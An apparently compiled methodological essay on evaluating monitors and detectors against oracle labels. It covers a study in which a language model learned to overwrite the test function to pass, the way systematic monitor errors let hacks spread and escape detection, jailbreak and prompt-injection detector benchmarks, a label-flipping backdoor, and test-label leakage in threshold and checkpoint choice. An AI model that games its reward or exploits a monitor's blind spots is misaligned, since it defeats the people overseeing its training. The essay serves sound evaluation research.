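Reward hacking happens when a model in training earns the reward without doing the task. A developer can run a monitor during training and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags reward hacking. An oracle arm replaces the monitor with the ground-truth labels to show how well the penalty works when detection is never wrong.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on programming problems. A solution earned 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. They left a loophole that let a solution replace the function that runs the tests, and so pass without solving the problem. They ran each experiment ten times with the training data in different orders. Without a monitor, all ten runs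 ended in reward hacking.

They compared several monitors:

- the true labels, which came from running the real tests
- the true labels with some flipped at random, to simulate monitors that are right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and which they had trained on other kinds of deception
- a judge, which is a larger language model (Qwen3 235B) that reads the solution and scores it for signs of reward hacking

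A run counted as a failure if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions. It also counted as a failure if the share of correct solutions fell below about half its starting level, because a model that produces nothing useful might not hack either.

Wong and colleagues explain the results for the flipped labels by comparing what a hack earns on average with what an honest attempt earns. The penalty was 3.0, the same as the reward for passing the tests. A hack earns 3.5 points before the penalty, and a monitor with 90% accuracy catches it nine times in ten. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the stage of training when hacking tends to take off. The averages are

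**hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8**

**honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25**

Honesty pays better, so training should discourage the hack. (The paper describes the last term as penalties on 10% of the correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 requires penalties on 10% of all honest attempts. Penalising only the correct ones would give about 1.45.)

At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives an expected reward of 3.5 − 0.7 × 3.0 = 1.4 for a hack, more than twice the 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.65 for an honest attempt. With this penalty, the two rewards are equal when the accuracy is 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems that the model can solve honestly. That accuracy is 82.5% when the model can solve 35% of the problems, and 90% when it can solve 20%, as it could at the start.

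These averages don't show what happens on problems the model can't solve at all. On those, an honest attempt earns only 0.2 on average under the 90% monitor, while a hack earns 0.8. With perfect labels both earn 0.5, so the hack has no advantage. To remove the advantage at 90% accuracy, the penalty would have to be at least 3.75. On these problems, the penalty that is large enough for the oracle arm is therefore too small for any monitor that makes mistakes at random.

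Raising the penalty is also risky. Wong and colleagues tried penalties that increased with the probe's score, up to twice the usual size, and 40% of those runs collapsed into useless answers.

### Real monitors did worse than simulated ones

Most runs still ended in reward hacking when the probe or the judge was the monitor. Labels simulating monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented it at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Wong and colleagues conclude that the pattern of a monitor's errors may matter more than their number.

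The comparison is not quite fair, because accuracy combines two rates that affect the reward differently. The next table repeats the calculation for each monitor. For the real monitors, the rates are those Wong and colleagues measured before training. Honest attempts are again assumed to succeed 35% of the time.

| Monitor | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
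|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| 30% of labels flipped | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% of labels flipped | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

The judge was right 86% of the time mainly because it rarely flagged honest solutions. It missed a third of the hacks, so from the start hacks earned slightly more reward than honest solutions. A simulated monitor with 86% accuracy would have caught 86% of the hacks, and honest solutions would have earned more. The judge would therefore have done worse than a simulated monitor of the same accuracy even if the model had never adapted to it.

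The probe is closest to the 70% arm on this measure. Hacking has an advantage of 0.71 points against the probe and 0.75 against the 70% arm. If the 70% arm still prevented more hacking than the probe, the pattern of errors would be a good explanation, but Wong and colleagues say only that the simulated monitors matched or beat the real ones.

Comparing two judges gives better support for their conclusion. Before training, GLM 5.1 caught 67% of the hacks and raised false alarms on 4.2% of the other solutions, almost the same rates as Qwen3 235B. Yet the models trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. The rates measured before training can't explain that difference.

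Models can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors during training. More capable judges lost less of their accuracy over a run. This probably explains GLM 5.1's better result, though Wong and colleagues say researchers should test more judges before relying on it.

A monitor's score on examples collected in advance can therefore be much too high. In another of their experiments, the model wrote short biographies and learned to pad them with invented facts. A probe caught 68% of the cases in a dataset prepared in advance, but only about 30% of those that appeared while the model was learning to hack.

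### Why random errors are kinder than systematic ones

Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of hacks at first. One misses hacks at random. The other always catches nine styles of hack and always misses the tenth, and all ten styles are equally common at first. With the penalty from the programming experiment, hacks initially earn 0.8 on average against either monitor.

Every style earns 0.8 against the random monitor, so the model gains nothing by changing style. Against the other monitor, nine styles earn 0.5 and the tenth earns 3.5. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded behaviour more common, so the tenth style spreads. When it makes up half of all hacks, the unchanged monitor catches only 50% of them and the average hack earns 2.0. If it makes up all of them, the monitor catches none.

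The same applies to false alarms. Random false alarms lower the average reward of all honest solutions equally, and their effects tend to even out over the 256 solutions in each training step. Systematic false alarms keep penalising the same kind of honest solution, so the model learns to avoid it.

Systematic errors also matter when nobody is training the model. If an agent misbehaves in three separate tasks and the monitor misses each case independently with a probability of 10%, the agent escapes detection all three times with a probability of 0.1%. If the misses instead depend entirely on the agent's style, which stays the same across tasks, that probability is 10%.

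An arm with randomly flipped labels usually overestimates how well a real monitor with the same true-positive and false-positive rates would perform. A second monitor may also add less protection than it would if the two monitors' errors were independent. Wong and colleagues took solutions from three runs in which the Qwen3 235B judge had lost 43% of its accuracy and gave them to three other judges. Those judges' accuracy dropped by 30% to 34%, although the model that wrote the solutions had never trained against them.

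### Is the true-label arm an upper bound?

A real monitor can still do better than a simulated one with higher accuracy. In December 2025, Wong and colleagues published preliminary results from an earlier version of the programming experiment, with three runs per arm. A probe that was right about 80% of the time during training prevented reward hacking in all three runs. When labels were used to simulate a monitor with 90% accuracy, one of the three runs ended in hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

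The probe and the true labels can't be ranked, because both kept hacking at about zero when the researchers used them for penalties. The probe's lead over the 90% arm depends on a single run. The probe also had an advantage over the one in the later study, because the researchers had trained it on examples of reward hacking from the same kind of programming problem, whereas the later probe learned from other forms of deception.

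The probe may also have succeeded because it reacted to behaviour that leads up to hacking. A solution is labelled a hack only if it replaces the test function, passes its own version and fails the real tests. A solution that replaces the function but also solves the problem is labelled harmless. Flagging such a solution is therefore a false positive, but the penalty discourages a habit that can turn into hacking.

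The 2026 study provides stronger evidence that this matters. In one arm, Wong and colleagues used the true labels to discard hacks from the training data instead of penalising them. Hacking still emerged in four of the ten runs. The filter removed every labelled hack but kept solutions that replaced the test function and happened to be correct. Those solutions still earned the full reward, so replacing the function became more common. When the researchers later improved their monitors for other tasks, they combined discarding with a high false-positive rate so that it would also remove many of the attempted hacks.

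The true-label arm is an upper bound on how well a monitor can find what the labels define as a hack. It may not give the best training result, because a monitor whose flags differ from the labels might lead to better model behavior. An evaluator can test this by adding a second oracle arm with a broader label, which in this case would flag every solution that replaces the test function.

A reference arm trained without the loophole may not perform best either. In the 2025 experiment, models trained with the loophole and true-label monitoring solved more problems than models that never had the loophole. The researchers were surprised and could not explain why.

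### How to build the arm

Before running any arm, the evaluator should decide what happens after an alarm and use the same action in all of them. For self-correction, this means setting the prompt, the number of attempts and the stopping rule in advance. The comparison should also include an arm that keeps every first answer and one that makes the same number of calls without a detector. If the questions have fixed answer options, the evaluator can calculate what blind guessing would score under the same stopping rule.

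When the action is a training penalty, the evaluator also has to choose its size. Perfect labels work with a smaller penalty than imperfect ones, so a fair comparison tries the same few sizes in every arm. Otherwise a monitor may look bad only because the evaluator chose a penalty that suits the oracle.

Flipping a fixed share of all the oracle's labels is an easy way to degrade it, but this ties the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate and can give odd results when real cases are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain misbehaviour, flipping 10% of the labels in each group gives a monitor that catches 18 of the 20 cases but also flags 98 harmless transcripts, so only 16% of its alarms are real. Its accuracy is 90%, lower than the 98% of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

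It is better to set the true-positive and false-positive rates separately. One degraded arm should match the real detector on both, and a few others should be somewhat better. The evaluator can then see how good a detector would have to be for the final result to be acceptable.

Wong and colleagues' medical experiment shows how little can be learned from a detector's accuracy alone. They trained a model to answer patients' questions, and it learned to agree with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis. A probe that caught 18% of these cases, with a false-positive rate of 10%, did nothing to reduce them. At a lower threshold, the probe caught 75% with a false-positive rate of 48%, but its accuracy hardly changed, going from 62% to 61%. The lower threshold, combined with easier training problems and a switch from penalising flagged answers to discarding them, reduced the behaviour to the level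 of a model trained without the faulty reward.

To model systematic errors, the evaluator can group cases by features that might affect the detector, such as length, topic or type of misbehaviour. The simulated monitor then misses every case in some groups and catches every case in the others, with the same overall error rates as the random version. The difference in results between the two versions shows how much the pattern of errors matters. The best guide to choosing the groups is the real detector's record on labelled cases outside the test set. In a training experiment, the groups have to follow a rule that a program can apply to new responses, because the model keeps generating them. Even this version may be too optimistic, because the real detector can have weaknesses that did not show up in the labelled cases.

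Finally, the comparison needs an arm in which a deployable detector triggers the same action as the labels, and the evaluator should check which labels were used to build that detector. Wong and colleagues set their judge's threshold using labelled solutions to similar problems, including examples of the hack, because they found it hard to calibrate the judge otherwise. A developer who already knows about the loophole could do the same, but one who wants the judge to find unknown loopholes would not have examples of them for setting the threshold.

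Every arm needs enough runs, and the runs have to be long enough. In the 2025 experiment, discarding hacks with the true labels appeared to work, with hacking in only 0.9% of the final answers, but that result came from three runs of 200 steps. The later study used ten runs of 400 steps and found the four failures. If the true failure rate is 40%, three runs will all succeed about 22% of the time.

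## Setting the alarm threshold with and without test labels

If an evaluator uses the test labels to choose a detector's threshold, the result is an oracle baseline, even if the detector itself uses no labels.

In an invented example, a test set has 10,000 items, including 100 real cases. The evaluator tries thresholds against the labels and finds one that catches 90% of the real cases and flags 1% of the harmless items. An operator without the labels sets her threshold on older harmless items, also aiming to flag 1%. But harmless items now score a little higher than they used to, so her threshold flags 3% of them. It is lower than the evaluator's, so it also catches a few more real cases.

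| Threshold | Alarms | Real cases flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with the test labels | 189 | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 48% | 0.62 |
| Set on calibration data | 391 | 94 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 24% | 0.38 |

The operator has to read twice as many alarms to catch four more cases. Someone who saw only the first row would expect about half of the alarms to be real, but three quarters are false.

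### Figures that depend on the test labels

"Best F1" is the highest F1 that any threshold achieves on the test set. *CRAFTIIF* (2026), which presents a detector for anomalies in time series, calls it oracle F1 and defines it as

**oracle F1 = max over τ of F1(y, s > τ)**

where y stands for the test labels, s for the detector's scores and τ for the threshold.

"False positives at 90% recall" is also an oracle figure if the evaluator finds the 90% point on the test set, because measuring recall requires knowing which items are real cases. To set the threshold for recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the evaluator needs to know only which items are harmless. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless texts it uses to report results, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. One of its test sets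 has 585 harmless texts, so the half-dozen highest scores among them determine the threshold.

A third version uses the threshold at the "best" point on the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. *D2H-AD* (2026) reports its main F1 scores at this point. The usual criterion is the largest difference between the two rates, which does not depend on how rare the real cases are. In the invented example, the difference is 89 points for the evaluator's threshold and 91 for the operator's, so this criterion would select the operator's threshold, with its 391 alarms.

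Best F1 can still show whether poor performance comes from the scores or the threshold. *CRAFTIIF* compares it with the F1 the detector achieves at its ordinary threshold. If the achieved F1 is much lower, the threshold is badly placed, but if the two are close, a better threshold would not help. *NV-Tesseract-AD* (2026) uses the oracle in the same way and keeps it out of the deployed protocol. On 5,000 anomalous and 45,000 normal points, its best F1 was about 0.24. Flagging every point would have scored 0.18, so no threshold would have worked well with those scores.

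F1 depends on the base rate as well as on how well the detector's features separate anomalies from normal data. A best F1 far below 1 therefore isn't enough to show that the features can't separate the two, contrary to *CRAFTIIF*. In the invented example, the evaluator's threshold has an F1 of 0.62. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items were real cases and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, its F1 would be 0.90.

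The achieved and oracle F1 scores also have to follow the same scoring rule. On the Daphnet dataset, the *CRAFTIIF* detector achieved an F1 of 0.641, higher than its oracle F1 of 0.527, but only the achieved score used point adjustment. With point adjustment, the oracle F1 is 0.887.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is computed without a threshold, so an evaluator who reports only AUROC can't have used the test labels to choose one. But the two rows of the invented example have the same AUROC, because they come from the same scores, even though the operator has to read twice as much at one threshold as at the other.

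A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is 94, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts misses every attack.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a very similar result in *Beyond AUROC*, which tested detectors for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a language model to produce content it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, uses the model's internal activations. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 94.2 for a family of attacks called SAA, which add a constructed suffix to a harmful request. It caught 11% of these attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%.

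Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internals. With false alarms allowed on 1% of harmless prompts, none of the four caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the twelve families, although average AUROC went as high as 96.2.

### Fixed rules

The simplest deployable threshold is a number fixed in advance. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this and several other rules on a backdoor attack, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In this attack, the attacker relabels 1,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 without altering the images themselves. A model trained on this data classifies 99.7% of truck images as deer when a faint pattern is added to them.

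The defender's task is to delete the relabelled images before training. Dey and Islam compared each image with its 20 nearest neighbours and used the share with a different label as its score. They measured similarity with DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels. (On an attack that turns dogs into cats, this score had an AUROC of 96.7. With features from a model trained on the corrupted labels, it was 54.6. With features from a model trained on the correct labels, it was 99.5, which they present as an oracle control and not as a defence.)

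Their fixed rule deletes an image if more than half of its neighbours disagree with its label. These are its results beside those of the other rules:

| Rule | Truck–deer: relabelled images caught | Truck–deer: images deleted | Dog–cat: relabelled images caught | Dog–cat: images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one half | 91.3% | 2,981 | 67.7% | 2,728 |
| Histogram shape | 99.1% | 5,746 | 95.7% | 5,917 |
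| 1,000 trusted images, 5% false positives | 93.5% | 3,367 | 81.9% | 3,739 |
| 1,000 trusted images, 2% false positives | 75.0% | 1,992 | 38.8% | 1,492 |

The fixed rule did much worse on dogs and cats, probably because they look alike. Dey and Islam counted 265 dogs in the training set that an attacker could relabel as cats without crossing the threshold, but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer in this way. Relabelled images are also harder to detect when they are neighbours, because their wrong labels agree.

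A threshold of 0.5 has a clear meaning for this score but may have none for another. Dey and Islam also tried a score that measures how much better an image matches the average of some other class than the average of its own. With that score, a threshold of 0.5 deleted 61 images on truck–deer and three on dog–cat, catching 4.1% and 0.2% of the relabelled images, respectively. Similarly, in *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026), one of the tested methods flagged nothing at any threshold from 0.01 to 0.5.

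### A quantile of harmless scores

An operator with a supply of harmless items can choose a false-positive rate instead of a number. Tehabsim and colleagues write the threshold as

**τ = Q₁₋ₐ({s(x) : x in C})**

where C is a set of harmless calibration items, a is the target false-positive rate and Q₁₋ₐ is the score that a share 1 − a of those items do not exceed. With 1,000 harmless items and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the ten highest scores.

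This method needs no examples of real cases, so the operator can't use it to estimate how many the detector will miss. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) shows how to make that estimate when some real cases are available. In one of its examples, a threshold set for 5% false positives would miss 1.69% of the faults.

Even when the calibration items are typical of later traffic, the realised false-alarm rate will vary. With 1,000 calibration items and a target of 1%, it falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. The hypothetical operator's 3% would therefore suggest a change in the harmless items rather than chance variation.

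The items used to set the threshold also have to be harmless. If the operator set it at the 99th percentile of unlabelled traffic with the same 1% of real cases, she would get only 100 alarms per 10,000 items. The evaluator's threshold gave 189 alarms, so her threshold would be higher and would miss more real cases.

In some evaluations this simple rule comes close to the oracle. *ContraLog* (2026), which looks for anomalies in system logs, used the 95th percentile of normal training scores on all three of its datasets. Judged by the test labels, the best percentiles were 96.1, 96.7 and 97.9, and the paper reports the F1 scores at those points separately as a theoretical optimum. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) uses labelled evaluation data to set the thresholds for its main results, and gives results for percentiles of fault-free data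 in an appendix. The same model came first with both methods. Some models scored higher with the percentile, so their label-based thresholds must have been optimised for something other than that score on the same data.

### The shape of the histogram

If real cases and harmless items form two separate humps in a histogram of the scores, a program can put the threshold between them without labels. Dey and Islam used Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that maximises the variance between the two groups.

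On dog–cat it caught 95.7% of the relabelled images, compared with 67.7% for the fixed rule, but it deleted 5,917 images instead of 2,728. About 4,480 of the deleted images had correct labels, compared with about 1,710 under the fixed rule. Its F1 was also lower, at 0.387 against 0.481. Whether the extra deletions help depends on how well a model trained on the remaining images performs, and Dey and Islam didn't train one.

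The method did much better with the second score, for which the fixed rule had been useless. On truck–deer it caught 88.3% of the relabelled images and deleted only 1,405 images overall, for an F1 of 0.912. About 92% of all images score exactly zero, which gives the method a clear peak to separate from the rest. An operator without labels can check the histogram before relying on the method. But the method splits any set of scores in two, so it would also delete images from a dataset that nobody had attacked.

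### A small trusted set

The last two rows of the audit table assume that the defender has 1,000 images with labels known to be correct. Dey and Islam include these rows only as a check, because the defender in their setting has no trusted data. The threshold is again a quantile of the scores of harmless items, but this time someone has verified that the items are harmless.

The false-positive rates were close to their targets. The published recall implies that the 5% threshold deleted about 4.1% of correctly labelled images on truck–deer and 5.2% on dog–cat, and that the 2% threshold deleted 1.8% and 1.9%. The trusted images presumably resembled the rest, which most operators can't count on. Recall was much less stable. Moving from the 5% to the 2% threshold on dog–cat cut it from 81.9% to 38.8%. Small adjustments are difficult because the score is the share of 20 neighbours that disagree,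 which can take only 21 values.

If the labelled set also contains real cases, the operator can choose the threshold with the best F1 on it, as *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) does with a validation set for anomalies in industrial control systems. She can instead choose a threshold that reaches a given recall. Both methods need many labels when real cases are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 labelled items contain ten real cases. If a threshold catches nine of them, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 55% to 97%.

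The evaluator should therefore repeat the tuning on several such samples and compare the results with those of a method that uses the same 1,000 labels for something else, such as training.

Dey and Islam switch to an oracle threshold when they compare their recommended audit with older defences. They set every method to catch 90% of the relabelled images, which requires the true labels. On truck–deer, their audit then deletes 69 correctly labelled images, while the older defence SPECTRE deletes 8,555. This is a reasonable way to compare how many correctly labelled images the methods delete at equal protection, and they say that it is not an operating point. The recommended audit uses a refined version of the second score, and they report no results for it under a threshold rule of its own. For the experiments that trained models, they had the audit delete as many images as the fixed rule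 did with the neighbour score. The attack then succeeded 0.2% of the time on truck–deer and 24.3% on dog–cat.

AUROC would have been a poor guide to choosing the audit. On dog–cat, a standard method for finding wrong labels scored an AUROC of 95.9 and the recommended audit scored 95.1. When both deleted the same number of images, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after the standard method and 25.7% after the recommended audit. The deletions come only from the top of the ranking, and most of the pairs that AUROC counts are further down.

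### An oracle threshold beside a cross-validated one

Valjakka and colleagues measured directly how much an oracle threshold adds. On 300 answers from each of three models, they compared human labels of hallucinations with labels from two automatic methods, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to it. The oracle threshold is the best one for all 300 answers, while the cross-validated threshold is chosen using two thirds of them at a time.

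The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Model that wrote the answers | Oracle threshold | Cross-validated threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Llama-3-8B | 0.403 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| ROUGE-L | Gemma-2-9B | 0.483 | 0.473 | 0.010 |
| ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B | 0.412 | 0.385 | 0.027 |
| BERTScore | Llama-3-8B | 0.387 | 0.318 | 0.069 |
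| BERTScore | Gemma-2-9B | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.000 |
| BERTScore | Mistral-7B | 0.415 | 0.394 | 0.021 |

Setting the threshold without test labels adds few errors. For ROUGE-L on Llama's answers, it adds eight in 300. Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.81 on a subset of the answers, so both measures fall far short of a human annotator even with the oracle threshold, and better thresholds would not fix them.

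Cross-validation keeps the calibration answers apart from the test answers, but both come from the same model and the same sets of questions. The gap therefore reflects the performance lost by setting the threshold on about 200 answers, not the effect of applying it to different kinds of answers, such as another model's. The best ROUGE-L threshold was 0.07 for Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral, whose answers are longer.

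A fixed threshold did much worse in the same study. A third measure used a language model to estimate the probability that the reference answer implies the chatbot's answer, and classed anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Its kappa was only 0.03 to 0.05 because it flagged almost everything. With an oracle threshold of 0.01, kappa rose to between 0.22 and 0.40. Valjakka and colleagues don't give a cross-validated figure for this measure, so it isn't clear how much of that improvement an operator could get.

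### When the calibration data come from elsewhere

To test what happens when the harmless prompts change, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. MTK's actual false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four language models. With only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%. Thresholds set on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave lower false-positive rates, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

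Setting the threshold using other ToxicChat prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4% but reduced detection. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% rate had depended on far more false alarms than the target allowed.

Detectors such as MTK also use reference data, which affect the scores themselves. MTK compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones that resembled SAA attacks but were not in the test set, and then reset the threshold for 5% false positives. These are the detection rates, averaged over three sets of examples:

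| Model | SAA attacks, original examples | SAA attacks, new examples | Other eleven families, original examples | Other eleven families, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, replacing the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts changed almost nothing, so the resemblance to SAA was what mattered there. On Mistral, the new examples made detection worse for every group. Chance also played a large part on Mistral, where SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100% across random draws of the reference examples, with the same test prompts.

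An operator who already knows about SAA attacks could add examples of them, but if the claim were that the detector catches unknown attacks, adding them would make this an oracle arm.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that a frozen threshold can appear to beat the oracle. It sets thresholds for prompt-injection detectors at 1% false positives on one source of harmless text and applies them to others. For one version of the detector Prompt-Guard-2, the share of missed attacks on one target ranged from 22% to 100% depending on the source. The oracle threshold, set at 1% false positives on the target's own harmless text, missed 68%. The threshold that missed only 22% must have been lower than the oracle's, so it almost certainly exceeded 1% false positives on the target. For another detector, ProtectAI-v2, harmless documents scored so high that even the oracle threshold missed at least 98% of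 attacks, and better calibration data would not have helped.

### A procedure

1. Fix the target before looking at any test scores. For most operators this is a false-positive rate, worked out from how many alarms people can read and how rare real cases are in actual traffic. The base rate matters a great deal here: Shire and Kim calculate that the precision of their best detector would fall from 89% to 7% if attacks went from one prompt in ten to one in 1,000.

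2. Set the threshold on separate data that resemble the traffic the detector will face. State where the data came from, how many items there were and who checked that they were harmless. If the detector uses reference examples, settle those first, because changing them changes the scores.

3. Freeze the threshold and run the test once. If the false-positive rate comes out too high, report it. Lowering it by moving the threshold and running the same test again produces an oracle figure.

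4. Report the realised false-positive rate next to the target, along with recall for each type of case and the number of alarms. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several calibration samples to show how much these numbers vary.

5. Then add the oracle threshold as a second figure, and say what it optimises. It should have the same target as the frozen one, so if the target is 1% false positives, the oracle threshold is the one that flags 1% of the harmless test items. Give both rates for both thresholds. In the invented example, the frozen threshold has 94% recall and the oracle 90%, which looks like a win for the frozen one until the reader sees 3% false positives next to 1%.

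## Choosing checkpoints and settings with test labels

An evaluator who sets the threshold properly may still have used the test labels earlier, to choose which version of the detector to test. Training a neural network usually produces many checkpoints, and keeping the one with the best test score makes the detector an oracle arm, even if training used no labelled anomalies.

Lu and Yan traced how test labels came to be used for choosing checkpoints in the shared code of UB-GOLD, a benchmark for detecting anomalous graphs. Its detectors train only on normal graphs. In May 2024 its programmers added a validation set, which also contained only normal graphs. Later that day they added a rule that keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation AUROC, but computing AUROC requires both normal and anomalous graphs. The next day they replaced the validation set with the test set, and every "validation"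 score since then has used the test labels.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a training run produces K checkpoints that are all equally good. A test set has a limited number of items, so each measured score differs from the true one by a random error with standard deviation σ. The evaluator reports the highest score, which usually has a large positive error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average excess has a limit:

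**E[highest score] − true score ≤ σ√(2 ln K)**

To derive it, let M be the largest of the K errors and t any positive number. Then

**e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ K·e^(t²σ²/2)**

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex. The second holds because e^(tM) is the largest of K positive terms, one per checkpoint, so it can't exceed their sum. Each term has mean e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K).

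With 20 checkpoints and a σ of 3 points, the upper limit on the average excess is 7.3 points. If the errors are also independent, the average excess is about 5.6 points. It would be 3.5 points with five checkpoints and 7.5 with 100, so it grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. The excess is proportional to σ, so a test set four times as large would roughly halve it.

The excess is smaller for checkpoints from one training run because they share much of their error. They are scored on the same test items, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. If the test set happens to contain easy anomalies, every checkpoint scores too high, whichever one is chosen. Choosing the best checkpoint adds to the score only through the part of the error that differs between checkpoints. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation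 of 0.75 would cut it from 5.6 points to 2.8.

Real checkpoints also differ in quality, so the highest-scoring one is probably both better than average and lucky. We can separate these two effects with an experiment but not with the formula.

### Four rules for choosing a model

Lu and Yan ran UB-GOLD's 12 detectors on nine datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, and compared four rules:

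- **Test labels:** keep the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC.
- **Last checkpoint:** keep whatever the detector is at the end of training.
- **Held-out normal data:** set aside 20% of the normal training graphs and keep the checkpoint that gives them the lowest average anomaly score.
- **Default settings:** train again with the settings in the detector's code repository, then choose the checkpoint with held-out normal data.

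The first three rules choose from the same training runs, so any difference in their results comes from the choice of checkpoint. UB-GOLD tuned the settings for those runs on the test labels, so only the fourth rule is free of choices made with test labels. Even its results may be slightly optimistic, because the detectors' developers may have picked their default settings on these same datasets.

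The next table gives the AUROC points that test labels added, with 95% intervals.

| Anomalies | Detectors | Gain over last checkpoint | Gain over held-out normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same dataset | 12 from UB-GOLD | 5.12 (3.97 to 6.24) | 4.13 (3.32 to 4.79) |
| From the same dataset | 8 newer ones | 6.69 (5.75 to 7.61) | 7.47 (6.15 to 8.83) |
| From another dataset | 12 from UB-GOLD | 9.84 (6.73 to 13.07) | 8.11 (5.36 to 11.00) |

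On the nine datasets, each of the 12 detectors gained at least 2 points on average over both label-free rules. The last row has wide intervals because it covers only five pairs of datasets.

A poor label-free rule would make the gain from labels look too large, so Lu and Yan tried several other rules on the same runs, including the lowest training loss and the checkpoint halfway through training. For the 12 UB-GOLD detectors, choosing checkpoints with test labels scored 4.1 to 5.2 points higher than every rule that applied to all of them. The largest gap, 5.22 points, was over a checkpoint picked at random, so the last checkpoint was barely better than a random one.

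Choosing checkpoints with held-out normal data worked best on average but sometimes failed badly. On a tenth dataset, MUTAG, this method gave the detector SEGO an AUROC of 14.5, while the last checkpoint scored 76.8.

Choosing by test score can also select a model that has barely been trained. The released code of another detector, GLADPro, reports the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the highest average test AUROC. On the AIDS dataset, that was the first epoch, with a score of 55.3. By the end of training, the score had fallen to 33.5.

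### A different leader

These are the average AUROC scores of the four best detectors under held-out normal data, with a simple reference method that uses counts of nodes, edges and small patterns and involves no neural network:

| Detector | Test labels | Last checkpoint | Held-out normal data | Default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVTGAD | 76.1 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| SIGNET | 74.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 69.3 |
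| GOOD-D | 72.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| OCGTL | 72.1 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 60.1 |
| Simple statistics | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 |

CVTGAD leads SIGNET by 1.4 points when checkpoints are chosen with test labels, trails it by 0.5 when they are chosen with held-out normal data, and is slightly ahead at the last checkpoint. The two detectors take the top two places under all three rules, but nine datasets aren't enough to rank one above the other. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Lu and Yan found no significant difference between any two of the 12 detectors under any rule.

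The order further down is less stable. The 12 detectors form 66 pairs, and the rank correlations that Lu and Yan published imply that choosing checkpoints with held-out normal data instead of test labels reverses the order of about eight pairs. Switching between the last checkpoint and one chosen with held-out normal data reverses about ten, although neither method uses labels to choose the checkpoint. Retraining with a different random seed reverses between two and five. The test labels are therefore not necessarily responsible when two detectors swap places.

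Changing the settings matters more, with about 18 pairs reversing order between settings chosen with test labels and default settings. The clearest case is OCGTL, which is 10 points better than the simple statistics with settings chosen this way but 2 points worse with the defaults.

### How much of the gain is luck

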